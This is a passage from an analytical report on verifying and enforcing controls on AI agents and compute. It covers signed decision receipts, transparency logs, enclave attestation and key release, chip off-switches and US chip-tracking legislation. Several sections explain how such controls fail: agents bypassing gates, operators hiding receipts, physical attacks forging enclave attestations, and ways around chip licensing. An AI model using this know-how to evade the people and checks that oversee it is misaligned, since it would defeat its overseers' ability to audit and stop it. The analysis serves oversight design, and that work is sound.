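A transparency log gives them a shared record to compare against. In June 2026 the IETF published an architecture for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as RFC 9943. Unlike Farley's draft, it is on the standards track. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote the RFC, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, mainly for statements about software, such as component lists and security test results. But the log treats a statement's content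 as opaque, so an entry could also be a decision receipt.

The issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, so it also acts as a gate, then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it. SCITT also calls this proof a receipt, although it is evidence about the log rather than about a gate's decision. In a log with eight entries, the proof contains three hashes, which a verifier can use to recompute the Merkle tree's root offline. Anyone with access to the log can also list an issuer's entries and find any conflicting accounts of the same deletion.

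The service could show different logs to different people unless auditors compare the signed roots they have received. Independent witnesses can also sign each root, so a dishonest service would need their help to show conflicting logs.

Registration doesn't make a statement true, and an issuer can choose to register only convenient statements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise against accepting a statement without proof of registration from a trusted service. Under this rule, an operator who wants to rely on a receipt has to register it. The rule does much less to expose an embarrassing receipt that the operator never shows anyone.

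### Signatures from the service that receives the action

In the schemes described so far, the agent's operator, or a gate that the operator runs, signs the receipts. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that an operator whose agent is under scrutiny should not write the only record of what the agent did. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt instead. For a database deletion, the signer would be the company that hosts the database.

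The host carries out the request or refuses it, then writes a receipt containing the outcome and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted receipt and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner's encryption key is in the authorization token that the agent presents. Because the issuer signed the token, the agent can't substitute a different key. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token and decrypts the matching receipts.

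Host receipts and gate receipts cover different facts. The host can attest to what happened to the database, which the gate often can't observe. But the host normally doesn't have the operator's policy, and it never receives requests that the gate refuses, so only the gate can issue a receipt for a refused deletion. An owner who collects both can look for mismatches. If the host signed a receipt for a deletion but there is no matching gate receipt, either the agent bypassed the gate or the operator removed the gate's receipt.

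Receiver signatures take little time to produce. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes long, regardless of the size of the request. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time. These figures exclude the network delay of sending receipts to a public log, but a service can send them after it has answered the agent.

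Figuera also uses the log to limit the damage from stolen keys. A thief with a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt, but can't backdate its log entry. Once the service revokes the key, owners reject any receipt signed with it that was logged after the revocation, whatever the receipt's date. This doesn't protect them against forgeries logged before then.

Sello still can't reveal an action that involves no participating service. A service can collude with the agent's operator and sign a false account. The log might also return only ten of the twenty matching receipts it holds. All ten would verify, and the owner would learn of the rest only by downloading the whole log or querying other logs that also received them.

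The biggest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have no reason to do this extra work for their customers' agents, so for now most organisations that want receipts will have to sign their own and get outside evidence where they can.

### Receipts built for replay

A receipt in Farley's format identifies the policy but leaves out the full request, so an auditor generally can't check whether the policy should have led to "deny". *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a framework called AgentBound, whose receipts are designed to allow this check. Each receipt contains the proposed action and references to the exact versions of three sets of rules: what the agent's credentials allow, what its owner wants, and what the target site declares about the action's effects. The agent signs the receipt, and the governance service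 then signs the content, the agent's signature and the verdict together.

In one example, an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. Its credentials permit this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review. The strictest verdict applies, so the campaign needs human approval. An auditor can later retrieve the same versions, run the rules on the recorded action and check that the result is still "review".

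Replay can reveal that a gate misapplied its own policy, but it can't show that the recorded action was the real one or that the gate issued a receipt for every action. The two signatures may also add little independence if one company runs both the agent and the governance service.

The auditor needs every old version of the rules and, if a rule depended on a classifier, that classifier and the same inputs. Rhodes and Kang's design also supports replay and stores inputs such as tool responses and retrieved documents. Their compressed record of eight events takes only 1.1 kilobytes, but for an agent that reads long documents, the stored inputs could take ten to a hundred times as much. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported measurements for AgentBound.

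### What a hash gives away

Replaying a decision requires the details of the request, but including them in the receipt can expose private information. Including only a hash may not keep them private, because a payment request can be as easy to guess from its hash as a salary. If an observer knows the recipient and the layout of the request, and the amount is a whole number of dollars up to $100,000, a laptop can try every possibility in about a second.

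Farley's format allows a plain hash of this kind for a tool's input or output. It also allows a preview of the first 256 characters, which is enough to hold a short payment request in full. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on raw prompts and arguments.

The usual fix is a salt, a random number that the signer hashes together with the value. Farley requires at least 16 bytes, which gives at least 2¹²⁸ possible salts for each possible amount, far too many to try. The result, called a salted commitment, hides the amount. The signer also can't later claim a different amount, because finding another amount and salt with the same hash is infeasible.

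Commitments also allow selective disclosure. Suppose a receipt hides the requester, recipient, amount and purpose. The signer commits to each field separately, combines the commitments in a Merkle tree and includes the root in the signed payload. To reveal the amount to an auditor, the operator hands over the amount, its salt and two hashes from the tree. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one without learning anything about the other three values.

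The signer should use a fresh salt for every field in every receipt. If two receipts reused a salt for the recipient, matching hashes would show that both payments went to the same place. The operator also has to keep the salts, or it won't be able to prove anything about the hidden values later. Selective disclosure may also badly mislead an auditor, who might see that a check was "satisfied" but not who vouched for it. Farley therefore requires operators to disclose a piece of evidence whole.

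Encrypting the receipt, as Sello does, hides the outcome and the hashes from the public. But the unencrypted header shows which service signed the receipt and includes the hash of the agent's token. Anyone who has the token can find and count its receipts, and the count alone may reveal when a company is busy and which suppliers it uses.

### Austria's signed cash receipts

Austria has required chained, signed receipts from most businesses with cash registers since April 2017, to stop them from deleting sales to avoid tax. Under the country's cash-register security regulation, the Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung, a signing device such as a smart card signs the data for each sale. The register prints the signed data on the customer's receipt in machine-readable form, often as a QR code. The data include the register's identifier, the receipt number, the time, the amounts at each tax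 rate and an encrypted running total of turnover, to which the tax authority holds the key. They also include a shortened hash of the previous receipt, which links the receipts into a chain.

Customers' copies make truncation risky. If a restaurant deletes its last three sales of the evening, the remaining chain is still valid, but any of those three customers may have a receipt that exposes the deletion. Austrian law requires the business to issue a receipt and the customer to take it outside the premises. This requirement also discourages businesses from leaving sales out of the register altogether, which signatures can't reveal.

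If the signing device fails and the business has no other working device, it may stay open and issue receipts with the words "Sicherheitseinrichtung ausgefallen" (security device failed) in place of the signature. Once a device is working again, the register must produce a signed receipt for a zero amount, and the business must report any outage longer than 48 hours to the tax authority. In gate terms, the system fails open, but each unsigned receipt shows the failure. During the outage the business could rewrite its unsigned records, though not the copies that customers have taken away. That risk is probably acceptable for two days of restaurant bills, but failing open would be a poor rule for an agent that can delete databases, because one unchecked action could do all the damage.

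### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require signed receipts, but two of its articles require logs. Figuera notes that Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and that Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for six months. Neither article requires a signature, a hash chain or an outside log, so an ordinary database that the operator can edit might satisfy both. Signed receipts would make the logs more credible to a regulator. But receipts as sparse as Farley's may not be enough on their own, because Article 12 is meant to help people trace how a system came to pose a risk, and doing so may require knowing the content of a request.

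These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into other products. An agent that pays suppliers or tidies databases isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own, so many of the agents these receipt formats are meant for may never come under the logging rules.

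## Verifiable Compute: gates and certificates based on Intel and Nvidia enclaves

An operator's own receipts are more credible if hardware verifies the software that writes them. The American startup EQTY Lab (2024) announced such a product, Verifiable Compute, on 18 December 2024. It runs AI work inside an enclave that spans an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU). If an AI system does not satisfy its mandatory controls, a "governance gate" halts it and can alert the customer's other software. If the system complies, it can receive a certificate that records the data and code involved and that an outsider can check in a browser.

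### What EQTY Lab has claimed and shown

Most of the public information about Verifiable Compute comes from EQTY Lab and its partners. The company said it was delivering the product to its first clients in December 2024. In July 2025, EQTY Lab (2025) announced that the software also ran on Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, using machines at SCAN, a British cloud provider. Accenture had not yet tested it for public-sector customers. Hedera, whose public ledger time-stamps the certificates, refers to a launch in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with deliveries in 2024. It's unclear how many customers use the product for real work.

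The best public demonstration of Verifiable Compute covers its certificate. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for EQTY Lab, Morrison presented the record of a brain-imaging model called MindEye 2. An auditor could follow a chain of hashes through the model's training, tuning and benchmark tests without seeing the data or rerunning the work. Morrison said the record also showed that the work ran on chips in North Carolina. An Intel attestation does not reveal where a machine is, so the location must have come from another source, and the certificate is only as reliable as that source about location.

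There is less evidence about the gate. Morrison did not show it halting a run, and EQTY Lab's announcements do not specify which component halts it. If the gate is an ordinary program on the operator's own machine, the operator could switch it off. EQTY Lab also claims that the product can enforce the EU AI Act, but many of the Act's duties require judgment. Software could check that a signed risk assessment exists, but not whether the assessment is sound.

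### From measurement to certificate

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, is an outside test of the technology underlying EQTY Lab's product, but not of the product itself. CENSUS used a virtual machine on Google's cloud with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn the whole virtual machine into an enclave. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the Intel processor.

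Suppose a lab receives a model with encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone else runs a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key. A full run would go as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the system records hashes of Intel's TDX software, the machine's firmware and later stages of the boot process.
2. **Challenge.** The broker sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and puts the nonce and a hash of its public key certificate into a report with the measurements.
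3. **Signed quote.** Outsiders can't verify this report directly, so a small Intel enclave outside the virtual machine turns it into a signed "quote". A chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel.
4. **GPU evidence.** The virtual machine checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in development mode. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and Nvidia's attestation service assesses it.
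5. **Comparison.** The broker checks the signatures and the nonce, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. **Key release.** If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can read it. Otherwise it sends no key.
7. **Computation.** The approved software decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model, applying whatever gate the software contains.
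8. **Certificate.** The software records hashes of the model, inputs, policy and output, and signs the record with the private key from step 2.

CENSUS carried out the attestation steps and then uploaded a workload over the verified connection. A key broker would instead release the key at that point. The certificate in step 8 needs the same link to the quote. Without that link, an operator could attach a genuine enclave quote to a certificate written on an ordinary computer.

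The core steps worked, but CENSUS couldn't independently check everything they depended on. It couldn't rebuild Intel's TDX module from source to confirm its hash, so a verifier had to accept Intel's value. Part of the source for Google's firmware was also unavailable. The GPU's report covered its own firmware but not the driver that loads it. A malicious driver could undermine the encryption, so the processor-side measurements have to cover the driver as well.

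Intel and Nvidia offer a joint service for verifying both chips, but it did not work on Google's cloud during the test, so CENSUS had to link the two checks itself. In *Verifiable Compute* (AnandP), Intel says that EQTY Lab's framework can use Intel's attestation service. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore find out who verified the attestation behind it, and against which approved values.

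### Why withholding the key makes the gate binding

A lab can usually remove a gate from software on its own computers and run the model anyway. It can't do this if it has only the encrypted weights and the broker gives the key only to software that includes the gate. Removing the gate changes the software's measurement, so the broker withholds the key and the lab can't decrypt the weights. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on detecting and stopping a model that is already running.

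Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this arrangement for a company that licenses a model to a customer. The customer stores the encrypted weights, and only the approved program, started with the approved settings, gets the key. Checking the settings is important because one of them might turn the gate off.

An attestation usually covers only the software that the machine measured at launch. In Confidential AI's system, one enclave can host many programs that start later, and they all share the same attestation. If the broker relied on that attestation alone, any program in the enclave could request another program's key, so the company had to create a separate identity for each program and tie it to the attestation.

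The broker also can't withhold a model from an operator that already has the unencrypted weights, such as a lab that trained the model or anyone who downloaded an open one. Key release could still control a lab's access to someone else's data, but it wouldn't stop the lab from running its own model elsewhere.

Even for a licensed model, the broker receives measurements, not prompts or answers. It can require software that refuses certain requests, but that software must recognise them, and it faces the same difficulties as gates on AI agents. Once the key is in the enclave's memory, the broker can't take it back, so any later halt depends on the approved software.

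### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to give this kind of gate a common format. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it in September 2026 as an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the specification is for developers whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure the customers control.

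The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence that the broker must receive. The model's developer and the custodian, who operates the broker, both sign it. The broker must also be set in advance to accept a specific manifest. Otherwise a customer could present one with looser requirements, signed with new keys, just as a forger could include their own public key with a fake receipt.

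The customer's software must renew its permission at set intervals. If permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and erase the key. The developer can therefore cut off a customer by having the custodian refuse renewal. The gate also fails closed, so a long outage at the broker would stop the model for customers who had done nothing wrong. The cutoff depends on the approved software to erase the key, and the software needs a trustworthy clock to do so on time.

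The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the public demonstration. The program makes two requests to the broker. The broker releases the key when the first request reports an approved measurement, but refuses the second request because it reports a changed measurement that is not on the approved list.

The demonstration shows that the comparison works, but not that an enclave can protect a model. It uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it loads no weights. The broker and the workload run in the same ordinary Python process. The 91 tests included with the specification also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

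OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers in commercial clouds. That would be much better evidence, but running the public demonstration doesn't reproduce that test. Even on real hardware, the customer can export the weights from a genuine enclave if the approved software has a function for doing so.

### The claimed 400,000-fold speed advantage

In its July 2025 announcement, EQTY Lab claims "over 400,000x performance boosts compared to conventional methods" for its hardware-backed tools. Hedera's version has "conventional cryptographic methods" instead. Neither company names the method or the workload, or explains how the difference was measured.

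The comparison is probably with a technique such as zero-knowledge proofs or homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data. It can't sensibly be with the same AI job on an ordinary GPU, because an enclave adds work to that job. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. A 400,000-fold advantage would need a baseline at least 40 times slower than that. Some proof systems might be that slow for a large model, but EQTY Lab would have to say which one it used as the baseline.

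Morrison's more useful figure, also a company claim, is that Verifiable Compute adds about 10% overhead to the computation. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 66 minutes. A method 400,000 times slower would take about 50 years, so no customer is choosing between the two. The slower methods also offer something different; a zero-knowledge proof, for example, doesn't require the verifier to trust Intel or Nvidia.

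### Measurements of GPU enclave overhead

For a customer, the relevant comparison is between the same job on the same chips with and without the enclave. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich made this comparison on H100 GPUs, as did Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) at Mozilla's Anonym unit in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) at Confidential AI tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential AI sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in reporting low overhead, though it also published some very high figures.

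| Test | GPU | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models, well configured | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running a model, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

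Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divide by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by the normal speed, which gives the drop a customer would see when turning on the enclave. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer on average for the first word of an answer, and the larger model reached its maximum load sooner.

Asad and Grunseid explain why the software makes so much difference. With the enclave on, each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. A language model can require about 180 commands for each step of its output. In a synthetic test, sending them one by one made each step take 2.41 times as long as without the enclave. Bundling them into a single submission reduced this to 1.04 times.

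The enclave also slowed the unpatched software in the table by making the GPU wait while the software copied each new piece of text back to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next piece during the copy. After a patch moved this copying into the background, the typical loss on a single GPU fell to about 1%. Training is harder to fix because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and the system has to encrypt all of it.

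None of these tests included EQTY Lab's gate or certificates, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long start-up and attestation take. But the key exchange happens when a model starts and at renewals, not with every prompt, so it probably adds little to a long job. I expect most buyers would accept an overhead of this size, but whether the attestation is genuine is a more serious question.

### Forged attestations and who holds the machine

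In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server forge Intel attestations. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a network of enclaves. WireTap affected an older generation of Intel enclaves, and TEE.fail extended the problem to TDX. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's enclave.

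Intel replied in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks were still outside the scope of its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD, whose enclaves TEE.fail also affected, took the same position and planned no fix. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The Ritual essay warns that software updates can't remove the weakness from existing chips.

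The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries about remote hackers and other tenants. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, and an employee who tampered with a server would risk getting caught. The position is much less reasonable when the machine's owner is the party under scrutiny. A lab that wants to hide a forbidden training run controls the building and can easily afford the equipment. It could produce an attestation for software with a strict gate, run different software, and issue a certificate that passes every check.

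The same forgery that threatens the receipt could also defeat key release. If a broker accepts a false attestation, it may release the key to the weights, and the customer can then copy the model or run it without the gate. The broker can't detect the forgery from the signature, because the signature comes from a genuine key.

A standard TDX attestation also doesn't identify who has custody of the machine. According to the Ritual essay, someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get an attestation that looks as if it came from a Google data centre. Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the essay appeared. An endorsement from a neutral cloud company would be useful, whereas one from the lab itself would only confirm that the lab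 holds the machine.

I would therefore give a certificate from a neutral host, such as SCAN, much more weight than the same certificate from a lab's own server room. But EQTY Lab markets Verifiable Compute for "sovereign AI", where customers want control of their systems, and OPAQUE designed its manifest for models on customers' infrastructure. Physical attacks matter most in these settings. Hedera's time stamps don't help if a certificate was false from the start.

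If the machine has to stay with an interested party, inspectors could guard it, or its owner could put it in an enclosure that erases its keys when someone tampers with it. Another option is to run the same job with several independent operators and compare the outputs. A single honest operator could expose a false result, but every operator that receives confidential weights is another place they could leak from.

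## Off-switches built into AI chips, and what US bills would require

A key broker can withhold a model's weights, but it can't stop a lab that already has them from running the model. A gate built into the chip would apply to any model run on it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes such a gate for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in training and running models. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block would stop its own part of the chip unless it had recently received a signed licence. Petrie has not built the chip, and the size estimates rely on other researchers' circuits.

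Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. That version would be ready sooner, but someone with physical access to the chip might have to defeat only one component to bypass it.

### How a chip would run out of permission

The authoriser is whoever decides which chips may run. Petrie leaves that choice open, mentioning domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement as options. A chip would get permission as follows:

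1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic that the blocks control does not work.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce.
5. Each block checks that the licence matches its nonce and that the signature matches a public key built into its circuitry. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
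6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

That logic must be essential to the chip. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. The controller in step 3 doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a licence it altered would fail the check in step 5.

The chip halts if no licence arrives, so no one has to send it an "off" signal. A thief could block such a signal by keeping a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, but couldn't forge a licence without the authoriser's private key. Engineers call this design a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

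The allowance is measured in operations. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day, so a busy chip might run for another half a day after the authoriser stopped signing, and a chip working at half speed might run for a full day. A chip that loses power loses its whole allowance, which helps against theft because a thief normally has to unplug a chip to take it. After a power cut, however, every chip in a data centre would need new licences before it could do any useful work.

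The blocks have no information about what the chip is computing, so they would allow a dangerous training run if the licence were valid and halt a hospital's X-ray analysis if it were not. Petrie suggests later versions could limit a licence to particular models or approved workloads. A separate proposal would add a second processor to check what a workload does.

### The size of the blocks and the chance of a repeated nonce

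Most of a block's transistors would be for checking signatures. A compact circuit for this takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

- 40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This figure is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, which equals their share of its area if they are as dense as the rest of the chip. It leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the blocks would still be small. The design work may be a bigger burden, because engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a chip without slowing it down.

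A block that repeated a nonce would accept the old licence again. To estimate the risk, Petrie counts all the licences that an authoriser might issue in five years. The paper's footnote multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹², but the footnote gives a total ten times higher, which fits 10,000 blocks per chip. With 10,000 blocks, the calculation is:

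- 10⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹³ licences
- 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces
- 3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

This is the chance that one new nonce matches any earlier licence, and it agrees with Petrie's result. The slip in the footnote makes no practical difference, because even if all ten billion blocks drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about one in six million.

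A broken or biased random-number generator is a much more realistic problem, and outsiders can't easily verify that a generator works. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could also avoid random numbers by building each nonce from the block's identifier and a count of the licences it has used. The block would keep the count in antifuses, memory bits that the chip can write only once. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses.

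Identifiers would also let the authoriser control which chips use a licence, which the main design doesn't allow. If a nonce is only a random number, the authoriser can't tell which chip it came from. An owner with permission to run 1,000 chips could submit nonces from smuggled chips instead, and the licences would work. The authoriser could limit only total computing. A licence for a nonce that contains a block's identifier works only on that block.

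### What an attacker would have to defeat

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and plenty of hardware expertise, trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips without being noticed. A harder case is a government that has the chips and doesn't mind who knows. It may have helped design or make them, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. In both cases, unlocking a few chips in a laboratory does not by itself mean the design has failed.

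An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to breach a computer system. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to disable all of them without damaging the circuits beside them. If each attempt to disable a block had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴.

But the attempts may not be independent. If every block has the same design, a flaw in the signature check or a stolen signing key affects all of them. Redundancy also doesn't help if a designer has left a route through the chip that no block controls. Such a route would violate Anderson's condition that a reference monitor always be invoked, and Petrie proposes auditing the layout to check for one. Petrie would also have inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes made during manufacturing.

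To reduce the risk of a shared flaw, Petrie would put several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use signature schemes that should resist quantum computers, and some would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, picked at random by the block. After 100 licences, up to 5,000 bits, half of the secret, could have been revealed, so Petrie proposes monthly licences for these blocks.

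Petrie's main design has one clear advantage over the Intel enclaves whose attestations researchers have forged. An enclave contains a secret signing key worth stealing, whereas Petrie's main block only checks signatures, using a public key. All of these defences are still theoretical, though, and nobody can measure how well they work until someone builds the chip and lets experts attack it.

### The cost of a chip that halts

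This gate fails closed, so any break in the supply of licences, such as a severed network link, eventually stops legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device as a backup. Longer licences make outages less harmful, but they also let a chip run longer after the authoriser decides to stop it. A three-day licence may be reasonable protection against theft, but it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous training run quickly.

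Losing the signing keys would be much worse than losing the network, because the chips would never run again. The authoriser can keep encrypted backups in several places, though each copy gives thieves another target. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences. Because the matching public key is part of the circuit, the authoriser couldn't replace a stolen key on chips already in use. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all.

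Another protection is quorum signing, in which several independent parties have to cooperate to issue a licence. If any three of five parties can sign, a thief needs three keys, and the chips keep running if two parties lose theirs. But any three parties could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but it would let any one party stop every chip.

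Some chips would deny service by accident. If one block in a million had a fault that made it reject valid licences, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain at least one faulty block. Petrie expects manufacturers to handle such faults with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip. There is no similar engineering fix for deliberate denial, so a hospital or a foreign government that bought these chips would depend on the authoriser for as long as it used them.

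Operators who keep their data centres off the internet for security would have a further objection, because the nonces have to leave the site. Petrie estimates the nonces at roughly 10 kilobytes in total, which fits a chip with about 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount could hide a stolen password or encryption key, and random-looking data are hard to inspect.

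Chip companies take years to design and manufacture new hardware, and older accelerators without security blocks would stay in use for years after that.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to this subject, deals with where chips are rather than whether they run. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

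Congress may now pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, despite White House opposition reported by Semafor. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the *South China Morning Post* and Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. On 9 December the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers, which Bloomberg expected within days.

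Huizenga's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the requirements in detail, although the negotiators may have changed them since. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The amendment lists three examples and allows others:

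| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audit or inventory | The chips were at the approved site when the auditors came | Chips that the owner moves between visits |
| Periodic company attestation | A US-based or otherwise approved company states that it can account for all the chips | A false or careless statement |
| Location ping | The chip answered from within a certain distance of a known server | Who is using the chip, and where it is when it doesn't answer |

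"Attestation" here means a company's statement about its chips, not a statement signed by hardware. It has the same weakness as a receipt that an operator signs about its own agent. This is probably why the amendment requires the company to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could prepare for each visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors do use short-notice visits. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms instead of a year, and stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

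The March version of the bill, which Rehman quotes, would have required companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip. By June, the wording had weakened to a rule that "may include" this requirement. If Commerce left it out, a chip could miss its checks without the government finding out.

### What a ping can establish

For a location ping, a trusted server at a known address sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance to the chip:

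distance ≤ (speed of light × *t*) ÷ 2

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

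Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. To make a smuggled chip seem nearer, someone would have to extract its secret identity key and have another device answer in its place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

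Even a perfect location check wouldn't stop a chip from working. If a smuggler disconnects the chip from the internet, the server gets no reply, and at most somebody has to file a report. Under Petrie's design, the disconnected chip would stop once its allowance ran out. An authoriser could combine the two by signing licences only for chips that had passed a location check, a form of geofencing.

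The June amendment states that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, as Petrie's blocks would. This text would give little support to a Secretary who wanted kill switches, but it doesn't ban them, and the same list leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law untouched. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

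### The dispute over whether tracking would work

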